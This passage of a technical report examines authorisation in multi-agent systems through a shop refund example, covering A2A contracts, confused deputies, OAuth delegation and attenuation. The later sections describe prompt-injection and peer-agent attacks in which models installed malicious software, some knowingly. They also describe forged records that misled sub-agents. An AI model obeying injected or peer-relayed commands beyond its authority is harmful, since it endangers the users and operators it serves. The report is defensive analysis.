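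To deal with customer 12, an interface would have to state what a request means, where it came from and who is entitled to make it, as well as its form. It would also have to state which side checks each of these. For the refund agent, such a contract might read:

| Part | What it states for a refund | Who checks it |
|---|---|---|
| Form | A refund request has a customer number, an order number, an amount in dollars and an approval reference. | Code in front of the refund agent, even if the service agent has already checked. |
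| Meaning | "Approved" means that a supervisor has recorded an approval for this order and this amount. | Both developers, before the agents are connected. |
| Origin | Which logged-in customer made the request, and whether the approval comes from a supervisor's record or from the customer's own message. | The service agent's software records it, and the refund agent's software confirms that the record is genuine. |
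| Authority | Customers may claim refunds only on their own orders. | The refund agent's software, against the shop's records, when it is about to pay. |

The meaning of a field is the easiest part to overlook. Reid and colleagues use the term "semantic divergence" for cases where two organisations use the same field name, such as "deadline" or "authorised", for different things. They point out that a shared schema does not prevent this. In the shop, the service agent's developer might use "approved" for any refund that fits the published policy, while the refund agent's developer takes it to mean that a supervisor signed off. Both agents would then work as designed, and the shop would pay refunds that no supervisor had seen. Code that inspects one message cannot detect this, because the message is correct by the sender's definition. The developers have to agree on the term beforehand. Reid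 and colleagues also suggest that both agents state the terms of a transaction in a structured form before committing to it, which gives people and monitoring software something to compare.

A record of origin has to cover each fact in a request, not only the request as a whole. A record that customer 12 asked for the refund would be accurate, but it would not show that the approval came from an unreliable source.

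A2A allows such a contract through extensions, which can define typed fields in a message's metadata. An agent can mark an extension as required, and a caller that doesn't declare support for it receives an error. The shop could write a refund extension with all the fields above and require it. A caller's declaration of support doesn't guarantee that the contents are valid, so the refund agent would still have to check them. An outside agent whose developer didn't know about the extension could not request a refund.

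The specification includes an example in which a client asks for a list of open IT tickets and attaches a content schema, but the schema defines the format of the reply rather than the request.

### Who should make the check?

The calling agent has more information about the user. The service agent's software has customer 12's login and the whole conversation, and the agent can ask what the customer meant. It has much less information about what happens after it passes the request on. The refund agent's side has the payment system, the order records and the list of approvals, but has had no contact with the customer.

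A2A places nearly all the duties on the server, the agent being called, which must authenticate the caller, validate the input and authorise the action. The client's duties mostly concern the connection, such as stating which protocol version it uses, and the specification recommends that the client check the server's identity. The general provision on sanitising content applies to every implementation, but no rule requires a client to state on whose behalf it is asking or to separate what it knows from what a user told it.

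Security lists have so far concentrated on messages in transit. In December 2025, OWASP, a nonprofit known for its rankings of software weaknesses, published a *Top 10 for Agentic Applications* for 2026. Item ASI07 is insecure communication between agents, which OWASP (2025) illustrates with forged messages that "misdirected entire clusters". TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* attributes this risk to messages without authentication or protection. *OWASP Top 10 Agentic Applications*, a guide to the list by the security company Aikido, adds messages that nobody has "semantically validated", that is, checked for content as well as sender.

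Authentication and encryption would not have stopped the shop's bad refund, because the genuine service agent sent the request and nobody altered it on the way. Only the semantic check applies, and A2A offers no method for it.

Reid and colleagues go further in specifying who must check. Citing the same OWASP list, they recommend that each agent confirm, each time it takes a privileged action, that the person or organisation it acts for has authorised the request. An instruction from another agent should not count as proof. In the shop, this would make the refund agent responsible for the decisive check, however careful the service agent has been.

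They then ask who is in a position to apply each control, and the answer depends on how much the two sides share:

- If one organisation runs both agents, it can apply every control itself. The shop is in this position, so it has little excuse for leaving the refund agent's input undefined.
- If two organisations connect their agents under a common agreement, each governs its own agent. The agreement fixes the shared vocabulary, requires joint tests and settles how to resolve disputes, including those in which each side maintains that its own agent acted correctly. The platform between them enforces the message formats.
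- If an agent deals with strangers on the open internet, no agreement exists. Its operator should assume that any counterparty may be hostile and limit what the agent can do.

The called agent's operator therefore bears a greater burden when it has less information. An operator may also be in the last position without realising it. Reid and colleagues warn that a system built for human customers changes when a customer sends an agent instead. Customer 12 might be shopping software, which would make the service agent a called agent with an upstream user it cannot see.

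But the called agent cannot make every check. In another of their examples, a company authorises a procurement agent to spend up to $20,000, realises during negotiations that it meant $10,000, and lowers the limit. The buyer's agent checked its limit only at the start, so it agrees to a deal above the new limit. The seller's agent had no access to that limit, so only the buyer's side could have caught the mistake, by checking again before it committed.

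A workable rule is to assign each check to whoever keeps the relevant record. The buyer has the spending limit, the service agent's software has the customer's login, and the shop's database has the order's owner and the supervisor's approvals. The calling side should pass on what it knows about the user as evidence and say where that information came from. The called side should make the final decision because it is the last to act before money moves. This also limits the damage if an attacker takes over the calling agent. The attacker could forge the customer's number, but could not change who placed order 7731 or create an approval in the shop's database, as long as the service agent cannot write to those records.

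Government guidance has not made this a duty. Singapore's media and technology regulator published a governance framework for AI agents in 2026, and the Australian Signals Directorate published advice with its Five Eyes intelligence partners. Reid and colleagues list both as guidance on governing single agents, but they cite the Singapore framework for two ideas that apply to chains of agents. The first is to tag each piece of data or instruction with its origin and keep the tag through every later step. The second, similar to Lisichkin's advice, is to give agents their own entries in an organisation's identity system. Reid and colleagues' own framework prescribes no specific controls and leaves each organisation to weigh controls against cost and risk.

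### The case for free text

A2A's designers wanted agents from different companies, built with different tools, to work together without access to each other's internals. Free text suits that aim because the two sides need to agree on very little in advance. It also handles requests that nobody planned for. Suppose customer 58 writes that half of an order arrived damaged, and asks to keep the rest and exchange the broken items if the blue ones are in stock. Free text can express the whole request, but the refund schema has no place for it, so the call would fail or the service agent would force the request into fields that don't fit.

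Free text also lets the called agent ask questions. An A2A agent can pause a task and request more input. In an example from the *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification*, an agent told only to book a flight asks for the origin and destination. An agent can also pause until somebody authorises an action, and a calling agent that cannot give the authorisation can pass the request up the chain to its own caller. The specification recommends sending the resulting credential directly to the waiting agent over a secure channel, because passing it down the chain could expose it to every agent on the way.

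The refund agent could have stopped customer 12 by pausing the task until a supervisor approved the refund in the shop's own system, without involving the service agent in the approval. But the pause is optional, and somebody has to decide when to use it. A model that decides from the text alone may not pause, because "Approved refund of $480 for order 7731" looks complete.

A language model can read an unfamiliar schema about as easily as an unfamiliar description, and models already do this when they use new MCP tools. This also weakens the argument that agents need descriptions to work flexibly with agents they don't know. A schema does exclude requests its author did not foresee. That would be a serious loss for an agent that answers travel questions, but a much smaller one for an agent that pays out money, since most shops would want an unforeseen payment to wait for a person.

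An A2A message can contain both text and structured data in separate parts, so developers do not have to choose one form for the whole message. Reid and colleagues found that some customer-service systems add structured fields from the router agent to the conversation they forward. The shop could put the customer's own words in one part and the order, amount and login in another. The refund agent's model could then read the customer's words to understand the problem, while the payment code took its values only from the structured fields. If the model wrote those values itself after reading both parts, the customer's text could still influence the payment.

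## Whose permissions should the called agent use?

Even if the shop has fixed its interface so that customer 12 and order 7731 reach the refund agent in separate, reliable fields, the refund agent's software still needs a rule about whose permissions to apply. It could apply the refund agent's, the service agent's, the customer's, or only those that all three share.

| Permissions used | Customer 12 requests a refund on order 7731 | Main weakness |
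|---|---|---|
| The refund agent's own | The shop pays, because the refund agent may pay on any order. | Every caller gains the refund agent's full powers. |
| The service agent's | The shop pays, because the service agent may request refunds for any customer. | An agent that serves everyone needs permissions wide enough for everyone. |
| The customer's | The shop refuses, because customers may claim only on their own orders. | A powerful user lends all their powers to every agent that handles their request. |
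| Only what all three share | The shop refuses, for the same reason. | The shop must describe permissions in a way that lets software compare them. |

The customer's permissions and the shared ones lead to the same result for customer 12, but not for a user with broad permissions. A shop manager may refund any order, change prices and close accounts. If the manager asks where a parcel is, and the agents run with the manager's permissions, a hidden instruction in the courier's update could make them use any of those powers. With shared permissions, the agents could not change a price, because neither agent has its own permission to do so.

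### When is the refund agent a confused deputy?

Siu, He and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*, give the confused deputy a formal definition. They draw permissions as a graph whose points are users, agents, tools, files and databases. An edge from one point to another means that the first may access or influence the second. R is the set of all edges. An agent is a confused deputy when three things are true:

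- (user, target) ∉ R: the logged-in user who started the task has no permission for the resource;
- (agent, target) ∈ R: the agent has permission;
- the agent's action accesses the resource.

In one example, an employee asks an agent for everyone's salary. The employee does not have permission to open the personnel database, but the agent does, and it runs the query.

Customer 12 isn't authorized to refund order 7731, but the refund agent is. If the agent issues the refund at the customer's request, it meets the definition of a confused deputy. The definition doesn't require injected text or bad intentions, so an honest customer who mistypes an order number can also cause the problem.

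To apply the definition, the shop has to choose a target as specific as "a refund on order 7731". If the target is the shop's bank account, no customer has an edge to it, and every honest refund counts as an attack. The shop also has to decide who the user is. The definition has one user and one agent, but the refund agent has authenticated only the service agent. If the refund agent's software treats the service agent as the user, the missing edge appears to exist and the payment looks proper.

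Checking that the customer has logged in is not enough either. Siu and colleagues class the confused deputy as a failure of "source authorization", but their formula for that property accepts any instruction from an authenticated source, and customer 12 has logged in. The refund would violate their formula for a different property, data isolation, which requires an edge between the source of each value in a tool call and the place where the value goes. The order number came from customer 12, who has no edge to that order.

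### An available tool is not a permitted action

The shop gave the refund agent its refund tool before customer 12 opened the chat. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) distinguishes tool availability, which determines what an agent can invoke, from authorisation, which determines what it is allowed to do. It adds that permission at one boundary does not carry over to the next. For example, an agent allowed to read a document may not be allowed to send it to anyone.

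*Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) examines whether popular toolkits for building agents make this distinction. It covers specific versions of the public source code of LangChain and its companion LangGraph, LlamaIndex, and the payments company Stripe's agent toolkit. For each, it examines whether ordinary code checks the actual values in a model's tool call, and refuses by default, before the tool runs.

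All three let a developer limit which tools an agent has, but by default none checks the values passed to those tools. LangChain finds the tool by name, usually confirms that the input has the right structure, and runs it. Stripe's toolkit adds a list of permitted actions and a restricted access key, but within those limits it forwards whatever amount, customer and payment reference the model supplies. Developers can add a check or a human approval step, but only if they know there isn't one by default.

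Mellafe Zuvic then built a mock merchant with real LangChain tools and gave it a fixed model output that redirected the merchant's payouts to an attacker's account. LangChain made the change, but ScopeGate, his own checking program, blocked the same call because the account was not on the operator's list. ScopeGate also blocked 48 prepared attempts to bypass it, and all 29 unauthorised calls from a model that was told why its calls were blocked and tried again. These results cover one program and a small number of attacks. An earlier version of ScopeGate accepted an amount that was not a number, until the tests exposed the mistake.

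The LangChain test used fixed output, so it shows what happens after an attacker has fooled a model but doesn't measure how often attackers succeed. For that rate, Mellafe Zuvic cites a companion benchmark of 27 models, in which the injected text presented the forbidden action as part of the user's task. On average, the 12 cheaper models attempted the action in 60% of trials and the 15 flagship models in 19%. He infers from prices that companies tend to choose cheaper models for high-volume work such as customer service, but he has no data on which models they run.

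He calls the toolkits confused deputies "by default", which is a little harsh, since a general toolkit, like A2A, has to leave refund rules to the shop. He doesn't report a flaw in any of them, but his result means that installing one doesn't protect the shop on order 7731.

The list of permitted values that the shop gives ScopeGate must contain only customer 12's own orders, because a list of all genuine orders would include order 7731. Ordinary software must load customer 12's orders from the shop's records, so the software on the refund agent's side needs reliable evidence of who the customer is.

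### A token that names both the user and the agent

OAuth, a widely used standard for giving programs limited access to accounts, has had a way to supply this evidence since 2020. Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, in *RFC 8693*, define a "token exchange", in which a program trades one access token for another that suits the next service in the chain. In the shop it would work like this:

1. Customer 12 logs in, and the service agent's software receives a token for customer 12.
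2. Before it calls the refund agent, that software sends the shop's authorisation server two tokens, one for customer 12 and one for the service agent. It also states which service it wants to call and which permissions it needs.
3. The server checks both tokens and decides whether the service agent may act for this customer.
4. The server issues a new token with customer 12 as its subject and the service agent as its actor.
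5. The refund agent's software makes the same kind of exchange before it calls the payment service.

The token that reaches the payment service might contain this:

```json
{
  "aud": "https://payments.shop.example",
  "sub": "customer-12",
  "scope": "refund:own-orders",
  "exp": 1796472060,
  "act": {
    "sub": "refund-agent",
    "act": { "sub": "service-agent" }
  }
}
```

The top-level "sub" field identifies the person, and "exp" is the time the token expires. The outer "act" entry identifies the agent making this call, and the inner one identifies the agent before it. The server normally signs the token, so a model cannot change the token by writing "customer 58" in a message. The payment service can look up order 7731, compare its owner with the token's subject, and refuse the request if they differ.

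Jones and colleagues call this delegation, and distinguish it from impersonation, in which the new token names only the customer. An impersonation token would stop this refund just as well, but the payment service could not tell whether customer 12 or an agent was calling. The shop therefore could not apply stricter rules to agents than to people, or find out later which agent had made a bad call.

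Under the standard, a service must base its decision only on the token's main fields and the current actor. It must treat earlier actors, such as the one named in the inner entry, as information only. So the payment service may log that a refund came through the public chat agent, but it may not refuse the refund for that reason.

### Narrowing authority at each hop

Recording who delegated a task does not limit the permissions they passed on. Muruaga criticises token exchange for this, arguing that each step from user to agent to tool should reduce the authority, but nothing in the grant makes the infrastructure compute or enforce a reduction. The authorisation server can narrow the permissions if its owner has configured it to.

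Tallam (2026), in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, builds the reduction into the definition of who is acting. The actor is a "composite principal", meaning the whole ordered chain from the first person to the last agent. Each link i has a set of permissions Kᵢ, and each new set must lie inside the one before:

Kᵢ₊₁ ⊆ Kᵢ

This is attenuation, the rule that a step may keep or reduce authority but never add to it. Suppose customer 12 may track parcels, change a delivery address and claim a refund on order 7604, the customer's only recent order. The chain could then look like this:

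- K₀, customer 12: track parcels, change address, refund on order 7604
- K₁, service agent: track parcels, refund on order 7604
- K₂, refund agent: refund on order 7604

Order 7731 is in none of these sets, so no wording of the request can add it. Even an attacker who completely controlled the refund agent's model could obtain only the refund on order 7604 through this chain.

Tallam defines the chain's effective authority as the intersection of all its sets, K₀ ∩ K₁ ∩ K₂, after removing anything that has expired. If every step obeyed the subset rule, the intersection equals the last set, so computing it is a second check in case one did not. Each party also signs the step it delegates, so that nobody can remove a restriction unnoticed later in the chain.

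Tallam argues that attenuation rules out the confused deputy by construction. This depends on how the shop words its permissions. No customer may move money out of the shop's account, so if the permission is "pay from the shop's account", the intersection of the customer's and the agent's permissions is empty and nobody gets a refund. Hardy's compiler likewise needed authority that its users lacked. The refund agent needs one grant from the shop, which permits it to make payments, and another from the customer's chain, which determines which refunds it may pay. The shared-permissions rule works on the second grant, where the permission is an outcome a customer can be entitled to.

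Software also has to tell when one permission is narrower than another. *Overlaying Governance* (2026) points out that attenuation requires ordering permissions by meaning, and that this ordering differs between fields. "Refund on order 7604" is plainly narrower than "refunds on own orders", but it is less clear whether "resolve the customer's complaint" is narrower than "issue store credit". Surapani and colleagues consider it unsettled how to describe a task precisely enough for machines and clearly enough for the user who has to agree to it. Zhou and Zhang describe systems that use a model to match permissions to a task. If the model chooses permissions that are too wide, cryptography can stop later agents from widening them further but cannot correct the original choice.

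*Overlaying Governance* also sets a numeric limit on how many times an agent may pass on its authority. A limit of zero forbids this, and a limit of one allows it once. If the shop set its refund agent's limit to zero, the agent could not use the customer's authority to recruit another agent.

### Ending a delegation

The example token in *RFC 8693* lasts one minute. A short lifetime limits what a thief can do with a stolen token, but it doesn't provide a way to cancel the token early. Jones and colleagues describe the exchange as a one-time event that creates no close link between the old token and the new one. If the shop cancels customer 12's login, tokens that agents have already obtained may stay valid until they expire, unless the shop has built a way to cancel those too.

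Tallam requires every permission to have an end date, and a delegated permission may not outlast the one it came from. But the model records the permissions each party held at the time of delegation. If the shop restricts customer 12's account a minute later, the chain still contains the old permissions, and the shop needs a separate way to revoke them.

Short-lived tokens also work poorly for slow tasks. A one-minute token will expire while a refund waits overnight for a supervisor. Tallam proposes that a controller renew the permission at intervals and log each renewal. This gives the shop a regular chance to stop, provided the controller checks whether the reason for the grant still holds.

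Zhou and Zhang list other ways work can continue after its authority ends. A called agent may keep working after the calling agent has changed its plan. A program that gets no reply may repeat an operation that had succeeded, which in the shop could mean a second refund. Revocation can also remove too much access when several chains lead to the same agent. Zhou and Zhang describe VERA, a system that revokes individual links and lets the agent keep its access while at least one independent, valid path remains.

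### What frameworks and standards provide

Dantuluri and Sundi (2026), in *Delegation Without Trust*, set the test that an attacker who controls everything a model writes should still be unable to exceed the authority delegated to the model. They derive eight requirements. Authority must trace back to a person's grant and can only narrow. Credentials must be short-lived and useless to anyone but their holder, keys must change automatically, and revocation must reach the places where software checks access. Each privileged action needs a reliable record. The last, which they consider decisive, is that software outside the model decides whether to allow access.

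By default, three widely used frameworks for building agents, LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen, met none of the eight. Dantuluri and Sundi tested LangGraph by running attacks with a scripted agent in place of a model, and inspected the code of the other two. MCP's July 2026 authorisation rules do better. They provide short-lived credentials and tie each token to one server, but they don't narrow authority at each hop or trace a chain of agents back to a person. Dantuluri and Sundi also compared nine identity and permission standards and found that no single one covers all eight. Token exchange can record the chain of agents. Macaroons are tokens to which any holder can add restrictions that nobody can remove, so they can narrow authority at each hop.

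Dantuluri and Sundi combined these parts in a broker, a program of about 160 lines that sits between the agents and their tools. In 2,000 simulated delegations, an attacker who had taken over a called agent could reach an average of 1.5 actions through the broker, compared with all 8,100 when agents shared one broad credential. They acknowledge that the size of this gap depends on how many actions they included in the simulation and how small they made each task. The broker rejected all 200,000 forged tokens, but an attacker who stole a token could use it by impersonating its rightful holder. The tests used no live model.

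Both work for VotalAI, a company that sells a product of this kind. But Mellafe Zuvic had independently reached the same conclusion about LangGraph, and a survey they cite suggests that practice lags behind even the incomplete standards. More than 40% of the 7,973 live MCP servers in the survey offered tools with no authentication. The surveyors tested 119 servers that used OAuth and found at least one authentication flaw in every one.

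Two recent proposals would change OAuth itself. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) argues that the existing specifications have no consistent way to represent an agent acting for someone across different kinds of token. *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) proposes rules for preserving and checking the chain of actors over successive token exchanges. Both are drafts, so companies that connect their agents to each other's today would have to agree on such rules privately.

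### Asking for more authority during a task

Attenuation can only take authority away. If refunds above $200 need a supervisor's approval, customer 12 cannot pass permission for one down the chain, because customers never had it. The supervisor has to add a new grant.

A2A's option to pause a task gives agents a standard way to ask for approval. *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026) stresses that the paused state grants nothing. An agent also must not assume that a credential obtained during one pause covers later messages in the same task, so a supervisor's approval for order 7604 would not extend to order 7731, even in the same conversation. The protocol doesn't define what an approval covers, how long it lasts or how to withdraw it, so the agent's developer, the credential's issuer or an A2A extension has to.

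AGNTCY, an open project that builds identity and discovery services for agents, is trying to fill this gap. *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* separates what the project's software enforces today from what remains a design. Today, an administrator can list the tools that an agent may call, allow or deny each one, and mark some as needing approval. The software checks these rules at each call, so a new rule can apply to the next one. When a tool needs approval, the software notifies a person on a registered device, naming the calling agent, the called agent and the tool. A supervisor in the shop would need more detail, because "issue refund" is the same tool for customer 12 and customer 58.

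These permissions belong to the agent and stay the same from task to task. Permissions for one task would need three things that AGNTCY has not yet built:

- a field in which the calling agent declares the operation it wants;
- a link between the approval notice and A2A's paused state;
- a signed grant that names the task, the permitted action, the resource and an end date.

Without that field, an A2A message does not name an operation, so software cannot apply a rule about refunds until the refund agent calls a tool. Under AGNTCY's proposal, the service agent would declare "refund, order 7604" alongside the sentence. The declaration could only narrow what the service agent was already allowed to request, because otherwise an attacker could gain authority by declaring it.

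A person who approves such a request would see the user's original goal next to the specific action. The goal helps the person decide, but software cannot enforce ordinary prose, so the grant can restrict only the action, the resource and the task.

### What a valid token does not prove

Even if the shop builds all of this, a valid token proves only which user's session the request belongs to and which agent is calling, not who wrote the instruction. In the ServiceNow case, AppOmni found that the agents correctly used the permissions of the current user, an administrator, while following a ticket author's instruction.

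Under the definition from Siu and colleagues, those agents would not be confused deputies, since the administrator did have access to the restricted ticket. But copying text from that ticket into one that a less privileged user could read would have broken their data isolation rule. To apply the rule, software must track where each piece of text came from, even after a model has read, mixed and rewritten it. Siu and colleagues treat this tracking as an ideal function, which real systems only approximate. Identifying which piece of text the model acted on is another ideal function, and developers have to infer it from the model's behaviour.

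Narrower delegation would have helped more than a better login. If the administrator's request to summarise one ticket had granted permission only to read that ticket, the record-management agent could not have opened another. Someone has to set that limit before the model reads the ticket. Mellafe Zuvic points out that if a model chooses its own permissions, an injection that corrupts the call can corrupt them too. But a limit set in advance may be too strict for legitimate work. Zhou and Zhang observe that an agent often discovers what it needs only after seeing intermediate results, as when one ticket refers to another.

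They suggest allowing information to influence a decision but not to authorise anything. In the shop, a courier's letter could count as evidence that a parcel is late, but only a supervisor's entry in the shop's records could count as an approval. Ordinary code can enforce this for the approval, which has its own field and database, but not for the model's judgement that the letter is genuine.

A token also doesn't show whether the user is telling the truth. Customer 58 could claim that order 7731 never arrived when it did. The permission check would still pass, because the login is genuine, the order belongs to customer 58, every permission set in the chain includes the refund, and nothing has expired. It should pass, because customers whose parcels are lost need it to. To catch the lie, the shop would have to look at the courier's delivery record.

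## Do models question a request less when another agent sends it?

When a customer falsely claims that a parcel from their own order never arrived, every permission check passes, and the refund agent's model may be the last component able to question the payment. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests and to ask about suspicious ones, but a model might do this less readily when the request comes from another agent. *From Monoliths to Swarms* (2026), a study of how attacks change when several agents replace one, lists this among seven properties that alter what an attacker can do. Its cautious claim, drawn from earlier literature, is that agents yield easily to their peers, which "might" lead them to trust a message more from a peer than from an outside source.

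### How OpenAI ranks the message

OpenAI publishes the rules that it trains its models to follow. The version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) dated 27 October 2025 ranks instructions by authority, so that a model knows which to follow when two of them conflict. (OpenAI has revised the document since, for instance in December 2025, when OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) announced principles for users under 18.) From the top, the order is:

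- root rules in the Spec, which no message can override;
- system rules, which only OpenAI can set;
- the developer's instructions;
- the user's instructions;
- guidelines, which are defaults that the context alone can override;
- text with no authority, which includes tool results, the model's own earlier messages, and quoted or untrusted text inside any other message.

OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* names OpenAI, developers and users as sources of instructions. A calling agent is none of these, and none of the five message roles in the Spec (system, developer, user, assistant and tool) is reserved for one. Its rank therefore depends on where the called agent's developer puts its text. The shop has several choices:

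| Where the refund agent's model finds "Approved refund of $480 for order 7731" | Authority under the Spec |
|---|---|
| In a user message, as plain text | A user's, so the model should carry it out unless a higher instruction conflicts |
| In a user message, marked as quoted or untrusted | None, so the model should not treat it as an instruction |
| In a tool result | None, as above |
| In either of the last two places, with a developer's instruction to carry out the service agent's requests | Whatever the developer has delegated |

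The shop will probably end up in the first row by default, because A2A already labels the service agent's message "user". The Spec's definition of the user role allows this, since the role covers input from end users but is also "a catch-all for data we want to provide to the model". OpenAI also acknowledges that a model running in someone else's application cannot determine whether there is an end user separate from the developer.

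When the origin of an instruction is unclear, the Spec says the model should lean towards asking the user to confirm before any potentially harmful action. In OpenAI's example, a user tells the assistant to follow the security instructions on a company wiki, and the page contains instructions to turn off two-factor login and give outsiders administrator rights. The assistant should ask whether the user really wants this. The rule works well when the user is a person who knows what they meant. In the shop, the refund agent's "user" is the service agent, which has already restated a customer's claim as fact, and if it passes the question on to customer 12, the customer will say yes.

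OpenAI also puts duties on the calling agent. It must not start sub-agents unless its instructions authorise it to. If it does delegate, it must ensure that every agent further down the chain keeps to the scope agreed with the user, meaning the permitted goals, the acceptable costs and the points at which to stop and ask. Those agents must also respect later changes, including an order to stop. OpenAI suggests recording the scope in fields such as permitted tools and maximum cost, so that the platform can enforce it. This resembles attenuation, but without that enforcement, the limit holds only as long as each model in the chain obeys it.

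OpenAI says that its models in use do not yet fully reflect the Spec, so the Spec's ranking of instructions doesn't establish how a model will respond when another agent instructs it. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) presents tests that OpenAI released to measure how closely its models follow the Spec.

### Eighteen models and three routes

The most striking numbers come from Lupinacci, Pironti and colleagues (2025), in *The Dark Side of LLMs*, who tried to make agents install malicious software on the computers they were running on. They tested 18 models available in July 2025, among them GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and delivered the harmful command by three routes:

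- **Direct injection.** The attacker typed it to an agent that could run commands on the computer.
- **A poisoned document.** An honest user asked such an agent an ordinary question, and the agent looked up a document in which the attacker had hidden the command from human readers.
- **A peer agent.** An honest user asked a question and the agent again read a poisoned document, but this agent could not run commands. It knew of a second agent that could, and passed the command on.

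Direct injection worked on 17 of the 18 models, the poisoned document on 15, and the request from a peer agent on all 18. In the poisoned-document and peer-agent set-ups, the honest user usually received a correct answer and had no sign that anything was wrong. Lupinacci and colleagues conclude that models treat other agents as inherently trustworthy, and that safety training has mainly prepared them to handle requests from people.

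The scoring makes the three percentages look more alike, and more alarming, than the underlying results. The team tried six versions of the attack on each model, up to three times each, and called a model vulnerable if a single run succeeded. On that measure, the whole difference between a person and a peer agent is one model, Llama 4. Counting how many of the six versions worked gives a more useful picture:

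| Model | Direct injection | Poisoned document | Peer agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 2 of 6 | 1 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3 of 6 | 0 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
| Llama 4 | 0 of 6 | 0 of 6 | 4 of 6 |
| Qwen3 14B | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
| DeepSeek R1 70B (adapted for tools) | 6 of 6 | 4 of 6 | 4 of 6 |
| All 18 models together | about 74% | about 58% | about 81% |

The more careful models lost most of their caution when a peer agent made the request. Models that would run almost anything had little caution to lose, and a few of them, such as the DeepSeek model, fell for slightly fewer versions of the attack when it came from a peer.

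### Did only the sender change?

Lupinacci and colleagues argue that they isolated trust between agents as the one relevant factor by keeping the agents' internal structure the same. But at least three other things changed along with the sender.

The standing instructions differed between the set-ups. In the first two, they told the model that requests or documents might contain text, explanations or commands. In the third, they told the called agent that other agents would invoke it "to complete specific operations", which amounts to telling it to expect orders and carry them out.

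The two agents also had different tasks. The agent with the poisoned document had a user's question to answer, and a command to install something was plainly irrelevant to that question, whereas the command was the called agent's entire task.

The wording of the request may matter most. In the first two set-ups, the attacker's text surrounded the command with pressure, including odd spellings, demands for immediate action and orders to disregard what the model knew. The calling agent left all of this out and sent only the command. Lupinacci and colleagues regard this as especially dangerous, because nobody has to trick the called agent. But the difference in wording could also explain the result, since such pressure is a warning sign and a careful model may have refused because of it. The called agent might have complied just as often if a person had typed the bare command under the same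 standing instructions, but the experiment didn't test this.

Some of Lupinacci and colleagues' observations are better explained by a flaw that doesn't depend on who sends the request than by trust in peers. In the direct set-up, five models recognised the request as malicious and ran it anyway. The team describes this as "capability implies permission", meaning that the model does the job because it has a tool that can do it.

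They also repeated the attacks on three models, GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, with much narrower tools. The first tool could only test whether another computer was reachable. Typed requests and poisoned documents still got all three models to pass the harmful command through it, but requests from a peer agent failed every time. The called agent took the computer's address from the message, which was all the tool needed, and dropped the rest. When they replaced this tool with one for a program that has an option to run other commands, peer requests worked again on all three models. The first tool reversed the three routes' order of success, which should not have happened if models simply obeyed their peers.

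The experiment shows that a command can be more likely to succeed after passing through a second agent, even with models that refuse it from a person. This is enough to worry anyone running such a chain, and it matches the ServiceNow case, where a ticket-reading agent recruited a stronger one. The experiment doesn't show how much of the increase occurred because the sender was an agent. All 18 models also date from July 2025 or earlier, and newer ones have since replaced many of them. The percentages apply to those 18 models when given one line of standing instructions about security.

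### When a weaker agent reports back

Trust also runs in the opposite direction, when an agent relies on a report from another agent it called. In the shop, the service agent might ask the parcel-tracking agent whether order 7604 went missing, and request a refund based on the answer. Wang and Mannby (2026) tested this direction in *Only as Safe as the Weakest Agent*, using two commercial coding tools, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, and their own small reference program.

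Wang and Mannby wrote 180 fictional facts, such as who designed a treaty, and put the records in a file store. They then added forged records supporting the wrong answer alongside the genuine ones. Two signs showed that a record was forged. It was older than the record it claimed to correct, and it lacked a reference line that every genuine record had. An orchestrator, the agent in charge, had to answer a question with two options. Wang and Mannby counted an error only if the system gave the right answer without the forgery and the attacker's answer with it.

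The orchestrator searched the files itself in one condition and had to rely on a report from a cheaper sub-agent in another. Claude Code used Opus 5 as the orchestrator and Haiku 4.5 as the sub-agent, while Codex used GPT-5.6-sol and the weaker GPT-5.6-terra. Other conditions tested the weaker model alone and a sub-agent as strong as the orchestrator.

| System and forgery | Orchestrator alone | Weaker model alone | Weaker sub-agent | Equally strong sub-agent |
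|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, a note signed by a senior archivist | 1 of 180 | 22 of 180 | 20 of 180 | 0 of 180 |
| Claude Code, five forged documents at once | 1 of 180 | 136 of 180 | 75 of 180 | 0 of 180 |
| Codex, a note signed by a senior archivist | 0 of 180 | 58 of 180 | 44 of 180 | 1 of 180 |
| Reference program, several sources repeating the claim | 0 of 540 | not run | 553 of 900 | 11 of 540 |

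Delegation by itself did little harm. Errors stayed close to zero when the sub-agent was as strong as the orchestrator, and delegating to the weaker model caused no errors in either product when the store contained no forgery. Errors arose mainly when the weaker model read evidence from a store that contained a forgery.

The title somewhat overstates the results. With five forged documents, the Claude Code system made 75 errors, compared with 136 for the weaker model alone, so the chain was considerably safer than its weakest member. However, the system got some facts wrong that the weaker model had got right. These rows all concern forgeries that the orchestrator could catch. Against a plain notice of correction, Codex's orchestrator failed 172 times out of 180 without any sub-agent, so delegation could hardly make it less safe. Repeating the false claim across several sources had no effect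 in Codex in either condition. Repeated runs on the same fact gave different results 13% of the time, so small differences between conditions are unreliable.

Claude Code let Wang and Mannby read what the sub-agent reported to the orchestrator. When the orchestrator opened the five forged documents itself, it pointed out the missing origin in all 180 trials. The sub-agent's report included that warning in only 96 trials. The orchestrator gave the wrong answer in 54 of the 84 trials without the warning and 21 of the 96 with it. This looks like customer 12's refund, where the summary included the claim but not the reason to doubt it. It's only a correlation, though, and for the archivist's note the same loss of warnings did not predict errors. Passing on the warning also isn't always enough, since the orchestrator accepted the forgery in 21 trials despite having been warned.

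Wang and Mannby simulated an attacker misleading one agent, which then reported its conclusion to an orchestrator that could not see the source. Five strong models acting as the orchestrator repeated the error in 751 of 757 trials. When the models were also given the source, they made no errors in 780 trials, although the first agent was still wrong. A model that cannot check a report has little choice but to believe it, so the 751 errors reflect lack of access to evidence more than gullibility.

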